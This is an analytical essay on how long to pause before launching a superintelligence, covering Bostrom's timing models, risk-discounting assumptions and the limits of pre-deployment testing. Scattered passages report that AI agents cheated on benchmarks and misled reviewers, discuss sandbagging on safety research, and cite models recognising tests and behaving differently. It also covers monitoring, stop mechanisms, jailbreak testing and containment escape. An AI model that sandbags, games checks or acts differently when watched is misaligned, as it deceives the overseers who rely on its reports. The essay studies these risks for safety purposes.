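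Models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Some also changed their preferences considerably when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals. Claude Opus 5 and the other models released after Fable 5 all agreed with the experts less often than Fable 5 did.

The researchers were not very reliable judges either. They agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and before Baig and colleagues selected the confident judgements. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* reasonably objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 did very little reasoning, which was too little for either to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may prefer the worse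 idea. But if agents produce thousands of proposals during a pause and experts disagree about which are good, much of the extra labour will be wasted.

A scheming system might also do worse safety research than it could, and hide that it is doing so. Developers who rely on a new system's help during a pause must therefore first find out whether it is really helping, and this is one of the things they need the pause for.

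They can reduce the problem by giving the work to a weaker model they have more reason to trust, or by giving the new system only tasks whose results they can check. Both precautions shrink the windfall, because a weaker model can do less and the answers to many of the important questions are hard to check.

Some agents cheat even when an answer is easy to check. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the cheating affected the methods the researchers reported. They caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

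### What supporters would do with the time

People who favour slower development have fairly specific plans for the extra time. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the July letter, gives a list that Mowshowitz reprints. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40%, while calling his numbers very approximate. He would use the time for:

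- much better interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model
- a better scientific understanding of how AI behaviour develops
- the automation of alignment research, and a great deal of AI labour on ambitious alignment projects such as those of the Alignment Research Center
- stronger control mechanisms, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned
- thorough investigations of individual incidents, including by outside auditors
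- a well-funded group of independent auditors with plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies
- ways to govern superintelligence
- preparation for biological attacks and pandemics.

A short pause could be long enough for some of this work. Investigators might trace the causes of a particular incident in weeks, and engineers could strengthen the controls around a system in a few months. An independent auditing profession would be much harder to build in that time, because auditors would have to hire and train staff and then gain experience with several generations of models. Governments usually take years to set up new institutions, and interpretability research has no obvious end point.

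Much of the list does not require a finished superintelligence. Auditors can practise on current models, and governments can prepare for pandemics now. If companies and governments did this work beforehand, they could use a late pause for work that needs the actual system, such as looking for new kinds of failure and adjusting the controls to fit it. If they left everything until the end, they might use up the very fast stage on tasks such as hiring.

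### Are a few months enough?

Bostrom argues that a short pause can be worthwhile even if it doesn't solve alignment. At the rates he assumes, the very fast stage lowers p from 20% to about 14%, and the year of fast progress lowers it to a little over 10%. Reaching 1% would take roughly a century, with p falling by only 2% a year for nearly all of that time. Bostrom would launch long before then, because he thinks people now alive would lose more by waiting than they would gain in safety.

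Making the risk very small before anyone launches would take either a long time or much faster progress on safety. This table shows how long it would take to cut p from 20% to 1% at a constant rate.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 70% | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years |
| 25% | 10 years |
| 10% | 28 years |
| 2% | 148 years |

Amodei's view is near the top of this table. Lifland quotes him from his November essay, where he says the risks can be made "very small" with "the right choices". Amodei rarely mentions international agreements in the essay, and Lifland infers that he thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. For an extra year or two to make the risks that small, researchers would have to remove roughly 80% or 90% of the remaining danger each year. That would be plausible if alignment is difficult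 but familiar engineering, in which researchers can find a model's faults, correct them through training and confirm that the correction worked before building the next model. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The AI Futures Project expects the work of aligning a superintelligence to take many years. Lifland says the group does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to do it, even allowing for companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up the research with AI. His standard is high, since he wants people to know that the system is safe before they build it. He thinks people can solve alignment but still lack some of the science, and that current tests may not reveal the faults that matter most. A developer could accept all this and still pause for three months to get the early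 gains, though Lifland would object to launching the system when the pause ended.

Yudkowsky and Soares would wait far longer. According to Bostrom, they regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. If the engineering has to begin with embryos, the team will need about twenty years to grow up. This plan makes sense only if today's methods will not work on a superintelligence and AI assistants cannot find better ones. In that case, researchers would start in what Bostrom calls the very slow stage. If they reduced the risk by 2% of its current level each year, a 99% chance of disaster would fall to 97% after one year and take more than a century to fall below 10%.

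Yudkowsky and Soares's position also gives a reason to doubt the windfall. Researchers have to run the finished system to study it, and Soares doubts they could contain it. If he is right, the first weeks of study would be dangerous, and a pause that began only after the system was running could come too late. Bostrom suggests that researchers raise the system's capabilities slowly, but this would help only if they noticed the danger before the system could escape their control.

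Suppose someone who is unsure which of these views is right thinks three months of work is equally likely to remove almost all of a 20% risk or almost none of it. On average, the pause would roughly halve the risk, which is a large benefit for three months. But nearly all of the remaining risk is in the case where the work failed, and another three months of the same work would do little to reduce it. The builders would then need to know whether the work had succeeded more than they would need a little extra time.

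The 2026 experiments are most encouraging about failures that people can already measure. Agents found useful remedies for ten of them within two days. If most of the danger comes from such failures, progress could plausibly be as fast as Amodei needs. But nobody has shown comparable speed on failures that have no benchmark, and the results from *TASTE* give reason to doubt that AI labour will soon achieve it. If a superintelligence killed everyone, the cause would probably be a failure that its builders had not learned to measure, since they would have tried to fix the others. This makes Lifland's longer timescale more plausible for getting the risk very low, even if the first few months bring large gains.

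Carlsmith guesses that a world able to coordinate well would delay superintelligence for several years, and that the early gains from the easiest alignment work would probably justify at least the start of that delay. He would have developers meet a safety standard at each level of capability before moving to the next, because each level may bring new failures. He therefore thinks it is misleading to imagine researchers solving the problem for good in one pause. Three months might be enough to make one system safe to use, but not to prepare its developers for the system it helps them build.

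## How long the pause should last

If the first months of a pause remove a lot of danger and later months remove less, at some point the builders should stop waiting. To work out when, Bostrom uses a series of models, each adding something the previous one left out. In all of them he counts only people who are already alive, and in the early ones he looks for the launch date that would give those people the longest lives on average.

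### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, the builders either launch a superintelligence today or give it up for good. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, the average would be about 1,400. So launching gives people longer lives in expectation if

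(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%. If a launch would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure has little bearing on a pause because it compares launching today with never launching, and most people in this debate want neither. It also depends on people being willing to trade a guaranteed 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400. Bostrom told a reader on the forum LessWrong that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable"; he meant only that life expectancy goes up.

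### When to launch a system that is getting safer

In the next model, the builders can wait while safety work lowers the risk. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g) and g is again the yearly rate of safety progress. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.69.

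A person's expected remaining life, if the launch comes after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years they would then have. To find the best t, differentiate E(t), set the result to zero and multiply through by m₁e^(m₀t). This leaves

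m₁ − m₀ + p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt) = 0.

Since p₀e^(−rt) is the risk at launch, the builders should launch when that risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and the wait until then is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk is already below p*, they should launch at once.

In effect, the builders launch when waiting no longer lowers the launch risk faster than it raises people's risk of dying before a launch that would have saved them. Suppose that p₀ is 20% and safety work removes half of the remaining launch risk each year. At first, waiting lowers the launch risk at a rate of 14 percentage points a year and adds only about two points a year to the average person's risk of dying too soon, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 2.6 years, the launch risk is down to 3.4% and is falling by only 2.3 points a year. This is about as much as waiting adds to the risk of dying too soon,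 so the builders should launch.

If safety work removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, they should wait 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 1.0%. If p₀ were 1% and safety work halved the risk each year, they should launch immediately, because 1% is below the 3.4% at which further waiting stops being worthwhile. This table gives the wait for other starting risks, using the same formula.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once p is down to | Wait if p₀ is 5% | Wait if p₀ is 20% | Wait if p₀ is 50% | Wait if p₀ is 95% |
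|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 9 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

The pause should be shorter if safety progress is very fast or very slow. With fast progress, researchers finish most of the work quickly, while with slow progress, people would die during the pause for little reduction in risk. For a starting risk (p₀) of 20%, the pause should be longest, at about 3.3 years, when safety work removes about a quarter of the remaining risk each year. If it removes less than about 9% a year, the builders should launch immediately.

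When progress is very fast, the builders launch early with a system that is almost safe, but when it is very slow, they launch early with one about as dangerous as when they finished building it. The second launch is early because Bostrom compares that danger with the near certainty that everyone now alive will otherwise die within a century. Someone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, and put p₀ at 99% with 1% of the risk removed each year, would get a wait of 35 years followed by a launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone, which it is hard to imagine them accepting.

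A reader on LessWrong worried that the wait would never end, because if the model gives a wait of three years today, it might give three more next year. This would happen only if the system never got safer. In the 20% example, the risk falls to 10% after a year, and repeating the calculation then gives a wait of 1.6 years, which is what was left of the original 2.6.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

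So far, the calculation has counted a year of life in the 25th century as much as next year. Many people care less about a benefit because it is far in the future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. After discounting, a life of 1,400 years is worth 33 years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. A successful launch would therefore give people less than twice what they have now, rather than 35 times as much. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest tolerable risk drops from 97% to 44%.

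Discounting makes a longer wait more attractive, because people have less to gain from reaching the distant future and still have their present lives to lose. The formula for the wait changes only slightly, with the discount rate ρ joining the other two rates:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

When safety progress is fast, r is much larger than ρ and the wait hardly changes, but the wait can change a lot when progress is slow.

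Superintelligence might also make life better, which would favor a shorter pause. If each year after launch were twice as good as a year now, people would lose more by waiting. This effect levels off once the improvement is large. With half of the risk removed each year, a p₀ of 20% and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify waiting 1.4 years. If life after launch would be far better than life today, a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

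The last adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, even though the average remaining life is the same either way. Bostrom models this by valuing a life of x years (after discounting and adjusting for quality) in proportion to x^(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution. His main value for γ is 0.26, which comes from studies of how people trade length of life against health. At that value, doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet.

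The next table adds these adjustments one at a time for a system with a p₀ of 20%.

| Assumptions | 10% of risk removed each year | 50% removed each year | 90% removed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | None | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

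When safety progress is fast, the adjustments change the best length for the pause by months and mostly cancel out, but when it is slow, whether to pause at all depends on them. The model gives little guidance in the slow case because no experiment can establish the right discount rate for a life of 1,400 years.

### Riches alone would not justify the risk

Most of the tolerance for danger in these models comes from the hope of a much longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) shows how much changes when AI offers mainly higher incomes. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a constant chance, δ, of ending humanity in each year of use. Society should keep using it until v, the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption, reaches 10% divided by δ. In the United States v is about 6 today, since economists value a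 year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

Suppose δ is 1%, so that society should stop when v reaches 10. If the value of extra consumption fades slowly (logarithmic utility), people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it fades faster, with a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction. If δ is 2%, they should never switch the AI on in either case.

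However, Jones finds that even cautious people can accept large risks if AI also lengthens lives, because the potential gain and the potential loss are then both in lives. So anyone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life should accept much less risk than Bostrom does, however rich it might make them.

This model is about how long to run a technology whose danger never falls, so it cannot be used to work out how long a pause should last. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended it to include safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had stopped at a local optimum and missed better solutions. With the new code, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile after all.

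### A pause that begins once AGI exists

The earlier models allowed a launch at any time and had safety improving at a constant rate. Bostrom's fuller model divides the time before launch into the years until AGI exists, which he treats as fixed, and a deliberate pause afterwards. Safety work during the pause follows the four stages described earlier. The model keeps the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the risk aversion.

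The table gives Bostrom's results when safety work removes 5% of the risk each year, both before AGI and in the moderate stage after it. Here p₀ is the risk of launching a system today, so if AGI is years away, safety work will have removed some of that risk before the pause begins.

| Time until AGI | Pause if p₀ is 5% | Pause if p₀ is 20% | Pause if p₀ is 50% | Pause if p₀ is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
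| AGI exists now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The claim that the best pause usually lasts months or a few years is based on these results. But the same three lengths keep appearing, and each is the point at which one of his stages ends. The very fast stage ends after 3.6 months, the fast stage after 1.3 years and the moderate stage after 6.3 years.

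The simpler formula explains why. In the very fast stage, when 70% of the risk is removed each year, it is worth waiting until p falls to 2%. The threshold for launching rises to 8% in the fast stage, at 25% a year, and to 32% in the moderate stage, at 5% a year. A system with a p₀ of 20% finishes the very fast stage at 14% and the fast stage at 10.5%, both above the thresholds for those stages. Its risk is well below the moderate stage's threshold, so the builders should launch on the day the fast stage ends.

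The length of the pause therefore depends mainly on how long the rapid progress lasts, and much less on how rapid it is. If the very fast stage removed risk at only 30% a year, the pause would still last 1.3 years, because the builders would still want to wait until that stage ended. If the stage lasted three months instead of a year, they would launch nine months sooner. Nobody knows in advance how long either stage will last, so the model is more useful to a builder as a source of a rule than of a launch date. The rule is to keep waiting while risk is still falling quickly, and to consider launching once it no longer is.

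Even that rule requires knowing roughly what p is. Another version of the model partly addresses this problem by having the builders run tests during the pause and decide based on the results.

The length of the pause also depends on how dangerous the waiting period is. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, perhaps because of new weapons, the 1.3-year pause for a p₀ of 20% would shrink to 6.6 months. If the death rate fell to the level expected after a successful launch, the pause would still be 1.3 years, because people who discount the future at 3% a year want the better life soon even when waiting doesn't raise their risk of dying. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the pause would be 5.1 years.

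### The death rate matters more than the 1,400 years

Several readers on LessWrong called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. In the first example, with a p₀ of 20% and the risk halving each year, replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens the wait only from 2.6 years to 2.5, contrary to one reader's suggestion that a million years would have produced "launch immediately" for every setting that was not extreme. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the wait would lengthen to 4.1 years.

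The death rate before launch is a more serious problem, because Bostrom's 2.5% a year is more than three times the actual figure of about 0.76%. Putting 0.76% into his formula lengthens the wait in the first example from 2.6 years to about 4.3 years and lowers the launch risk from 3.4% to 1.0%. This is a recalculation, not one of Bostrom's own results. When safety work removes only 10% of the risk each year, the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years and the launch risk falls from 19% to 6%. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

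Discounting makes the correction smaller. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the correction raises the wait from 1.9 years to 2.7 in the first example, and from zero to 2.4 years in the slow case. But it always lengthens the wait. Much of the urgency in the simpler models comes from deaths that would not happen during the pause, so even someone who cares only about people now alive should usually wait longer than those models imply.

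### Is a longer average life the right goal?

One LessWrong reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom explains that p can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. A procedure that would certainly kill 97% of people but give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, so it would pass the launch-now-or-never test. Nearly everyone would call the procedure monstrous, and a 97% chance of killing everybody seems even worse, because the procedure would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

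Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years, which his later models partly include. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers were the same. Some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. Their objection to unequal outcomes would count against the random killing, but not against a launch that either everyone survives or no one does.

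These distinctions are reasonable, but they don't show that anybody should run a 97% risk. The reader also applied the objection to the later models, where it is weaker but doesn't disappear. Launching at a risk of 3.4% is equivalent, in expected deaths, to killing 280 million people so that the rest can live much longer. A doctor may offer a patient an operation with those odds because the patient can refuse. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient leaves out the ability to refuse, and his formula can show only that the operation would be a good bet for the average patient.

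### Counting future generations

The choice to count only people now alive drew the strongest criticism. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation ignores ordinary people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that love for children favors a later launch but love for ageing parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis. He said he was not defending the view that only people now alive count as the correct one, but he thinks it is worth working out by itself because it may be part of a more plausible position.

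How long the pause should last depends heavily on how much weight the future gets. Bostrom himself took the other side in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, one percent of that future is ten million years. A pause of three months or thirty years is a negligible loss by comparison.

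But this does not mean that the builders should wait forever. In Binder's model, described earlier, they must still weigh the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If λ is the yearly chance of that, the builders should launch when the risk is down to

p* = λ/(λ + r).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's rule. The main difference is that it uses the chance that humanity dies out instead of the chance that a person dies. The table compares the two views for a system with a p₀ of 20%, without discounting.

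| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Half of risk removed each year | A tenth removed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 2.6 years, launch at 3.4% | 8 months, launch at 19% |
| Individual deaths, at the actual rate | 0.76% | 4.3 years, launch at 1.0% | 11 years, launch at 6% |
| Extinction, in a very dangerous world | 1% | 3.8 years, launch at 1.4% | 8 years, launch at 9% |
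| Extinction, in a calmer world | 0.1% | 7.1 years, launch at 0.14% | 29 years, launch at 0.9% |

Few people hold either view in its pure form. Some readers thought most people care strongly about humanity's future. Another reader doubted this, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked in the plainest way did not find extinction uniquely bad. Both sides could be partly right, since people can care about the future without wanting to sacrifice much for it.

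Even modest concern for future generations makes the optimal wait much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's first timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial extinction risk (p₀) of 20% that fell by a tenth each year, the optimal wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect about 1,000 more years of life each, down from 1,120, and the risk of extinction fell from 19% to 6%. Every optimal wait in that model became at least four years.

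The sacrifice achieves so much because launching somewhat late harms people now alive no more than launching somewhat early. In the example where the risk halves each year, launching after either one year or five gives them an average of about 1,230 more years of life, compared with 1,271 at the best moment. But waiting five years instead of one lowers the chance of ending humanity from 10% to 0.6%, so anyone who cares at all about what happens after their own death should prefer the later launch. Builders who are unsure of the right date therefore have good reason to err on the side of waiting, as long as safety is still improving quickly.

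If progress slows in the way Bostrom expects, the right length of pause for someone who counts future generations depends on the risk of extinction from other causes in the meantime. The following figures use Binder's rule and Bostrom's four stages, with a p₀ of 20% when AGI arrives and moderate progress of 5% a year. If the risk from other causes is 1% a year, the builders should launch after 1.3 years, exactly as in Bostrom's own model. If it is 0.1% a year, they should wait about 33 years.

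## What has to be checked before deployment, and how far tests can show it

The waits calculated so far assume that the builders know how dangerous their system is. In practice they will have only an estimate of p, and a pause has to improve the estimate as well as the system. Before deploying a superintelligence, they would need good evidence that:

- it does not pursue hidden aims
- its safeguards stop people from using it to do serious harm
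- nobody can steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- staff can monitor it and stop it.

Companies already check all four, and they do it quickly. Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a *System Card* (2026) on 1 September, and announced the next versions ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A full round of checks therefore seems to take weeks rather than months, at least for a developer who has just tested a similar model.

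### Hidden aims

Researchers look for hidden aims by putting a model through many staged situations and examining what it does. Most of the process is automated. A second model scores the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour, and interpretability tools give some evidence of what is happening inside the tested model as it acts. More computers can shorten such an audit, perhaps to a few days, but people still have to decide what the results mean.

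The results then become evidence in a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out such an argument in eight numbered claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. Anthropic gives four grounds for this: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and the alignment tests themselves. Later claims are about the safeguards that would limit the damage if the company were wrong. In the worst case, where the models do have such a misalignment, Anthropic considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

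Four grounds are much better than one only if they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a severe misalignment one time in five. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it only once in 625. But a model that recognised tests and hid its aims might defeat several of them at once, and the chance that all four miss it would then be closer to one in five.

The builders of a superintelligence could not argue that it was too weak to deceive them. They would have to depend on evidence about its aims, which is harder to get than evidence about its abilities.

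Developers sometimes learn more from accidents than from tests. In September Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Researchers can study real misbehaviour after an incident, but a proper investigation takes weeks. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on 26 August.

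### Misuse

Checks for misuse start with how much a model could help someone do harm. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

The company then limits who can get that help. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, and classifiers (programs that screen conversations) block dangerous exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Testers try to get round the classifiers, and in September Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, its most serious category of ways past the safeguards.

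This kind of testing finds only the weaknesses that some skilled people could find in the time they had. Attackers will be more numerous and have more time. However, as long as no single attack is catastrophic, a company can watch for attacks after release and strengthen its classifiers in response. It can also leave a safety margin by having its classifiers block some harmless requests, as Anthropic does because its model's hacking skills have improved. The builders of a superintelligence could do the same, and could open it to a few vetted users first to get some experience of real use before relying on the safeguards with everyone.

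### Theft and control

These safeguards are useless if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without them. Companies test their security by having people try to break in, and a successful break-in quickly and clearly shows that the security is inadequate. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's blog, cites news reports that outsiders had got inside Anthropic, in less than 12 hours by one account.

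A failed break-in proves much less, since a state's intelligence service has more people, money and patience than hired testers. Westover wants American AI companies to become secure even against nation states. Confirming that a company had reached this level of security would be hard during a three-month pause, and reaching it in that time would be even harder if the company had not started long before.

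A company can test its ability to stop a system more directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order. Engineers can time the halt in repeated drills.

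But somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company found out only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Closer monitoring takes a lot of extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Researchers can measure how good a monitor is by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many it catches, though the count is a poor guide to how well it would catch kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has thought to plant. A stop order also works only on computers the company controls, so it would not stop a copy that had already escaped.

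### Why the launch date should depend on the results

Tests can help builders find out how risky their system is, and so how long to wait before launching it. If they fix the launch date in advance, the wait is the same whatever the risk. Suppose safety work halves the risk each year. By Bostrom's simplest formula, a system that starts at a risk of 5% should launch after 7 months, and one that starts at 95% should launch after 4.8 years. If the builders waited three years in either case, they would launch the safer system more than two years late and the more dangerous one at a risk of 12% instead of 3.4%.

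Bostrom therefore adds tests to his model of a late pause. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the builders don't know which. Safety work lowers it through the same four stages as before. Each time the risk falls by another fifth, the builders run a test, and the probability that the system fails the test equals its current risk. They then revise their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep waiting.

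They revise it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. If wᵢ is the current probability that the system has risk pᵢ, its probability after a pass is

wᵢ′ = wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Before any test, the average of the seven levels is 50%. A system with a 1% risk passes 99% of the time, while a system with a 99% risk passes only 1% of the time, so a pass makes the safer levels more likely. Ignoring safety improvements between tests, the average risk after one pass is

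(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01) / 3.5 = 19.6%,

where 3.5 is the sum of the seven chances of passing. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Results so far | Average risk | Chance that the risk is 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 50% | 57% |
| One pass | 19.6% | 22% |
| Two passes | 12.2% | 10% |
| Three passes | 9.1% | 5% |
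| Ten passes | 3.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| One pass and one failure | 50% | 68% |
| One failure | 80.4% | 93% |

The first passed test lowers the average risk more than the next nine combined. Very dangerous systems rarely pass even once, so passing a few tests makes it unlikely that a system is very dangerous. After that, the builders mostly need to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 5% or 20%, and tests of this kind do that badly. Bostrom says such tests usually can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

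If running the tests has no downside and the builders interpret the results correctly, choosing a launch date based on test results can't do worse on average than fixing the date in advance, because the builders could always ignore the results and launch on the fixed date. In Bostrom's model it does better, because the builders launch sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing.

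The improvement Bostrom finds is small, partly because his tests are crude and infrequent. At the rates he assumes, the first test would come about two months into the pause, the second after seven months and the third after about a year and a half. Real developers would test far more often, and they would learn what to fix as well as whether to launch. But Bostrom warns that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has promised its investors a launch in June, for example, may go ahead even if its system fails a test in May.

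### How much a clean record proves

A real test is usually a long series of trials, and the builders have to decide how many are enough. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

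After 3,000 trials without a failure, the system could still fail once in every 1,000 tasks. If its users gave it ten million tasks a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

Computers can run millions of short trials, but long ones are much harder to fit into a pause. In the August passage that Mowshowitz reprints, Samuel Hammond says that METR had been unable to evaluate models' autonomy beyond 13 hours. If each trial were a three-week project, a three-month pause would have room for four rounds. To complete 3,000 trials, the builders would have to run 750 copies of the system at once, and somebody would then have to judge all 3,000 projects.

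The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand variations on one scenario provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. More seriously, a system might misbehave only when it had a real chance to take control, and testers can't safely give it one. Repeated trials also can't measure p, the chance that a single launch ends in catastrophe, because nobody can launch a superintelligence 3,000 times and count the catastrophes.

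### When the system recognises the test

Passing a test is no evidence of safety if a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well for that reason. In Bostrom's example, the average risk is 50% before testing. If safe systems always passed, and dangerous ones always recognised the test and passed too, the risk would still be 50% after a hundred passes.

A pass is also much weaker evidence of safety even if systems recognise only some of their tests. Suppose every system recognises half of its tests and always passes those. One pass would then lower the average risk to 39.9% instead of 19.6%, and three would lower it to 23.9% instead of 9.1%. Even these figures assume that whether a system recognises one test is independent of whether it recognises the next. If it recognised every test of a certain type, repeating that type would add no evidence. Testing would still be worthwhile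 because a failure would be strong evidence of danger, but the builders should learn much less from a pass.

By 2025, leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In experiments that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that awareness of being in a test made models less likely to act covertly, so some of their good behaviour was due to the test.

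Recognition of tests seems to have become more common since then. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far the model under test treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's belief that it is being tested to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

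That 43% of the audit may still be useful, but nobody can tell how much to discount the results without an estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no indication of this, or even of the direction of the change. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. But a model might also behave worse, for example by taking risks in a hacking exercise because it assumes the targets aren't real.

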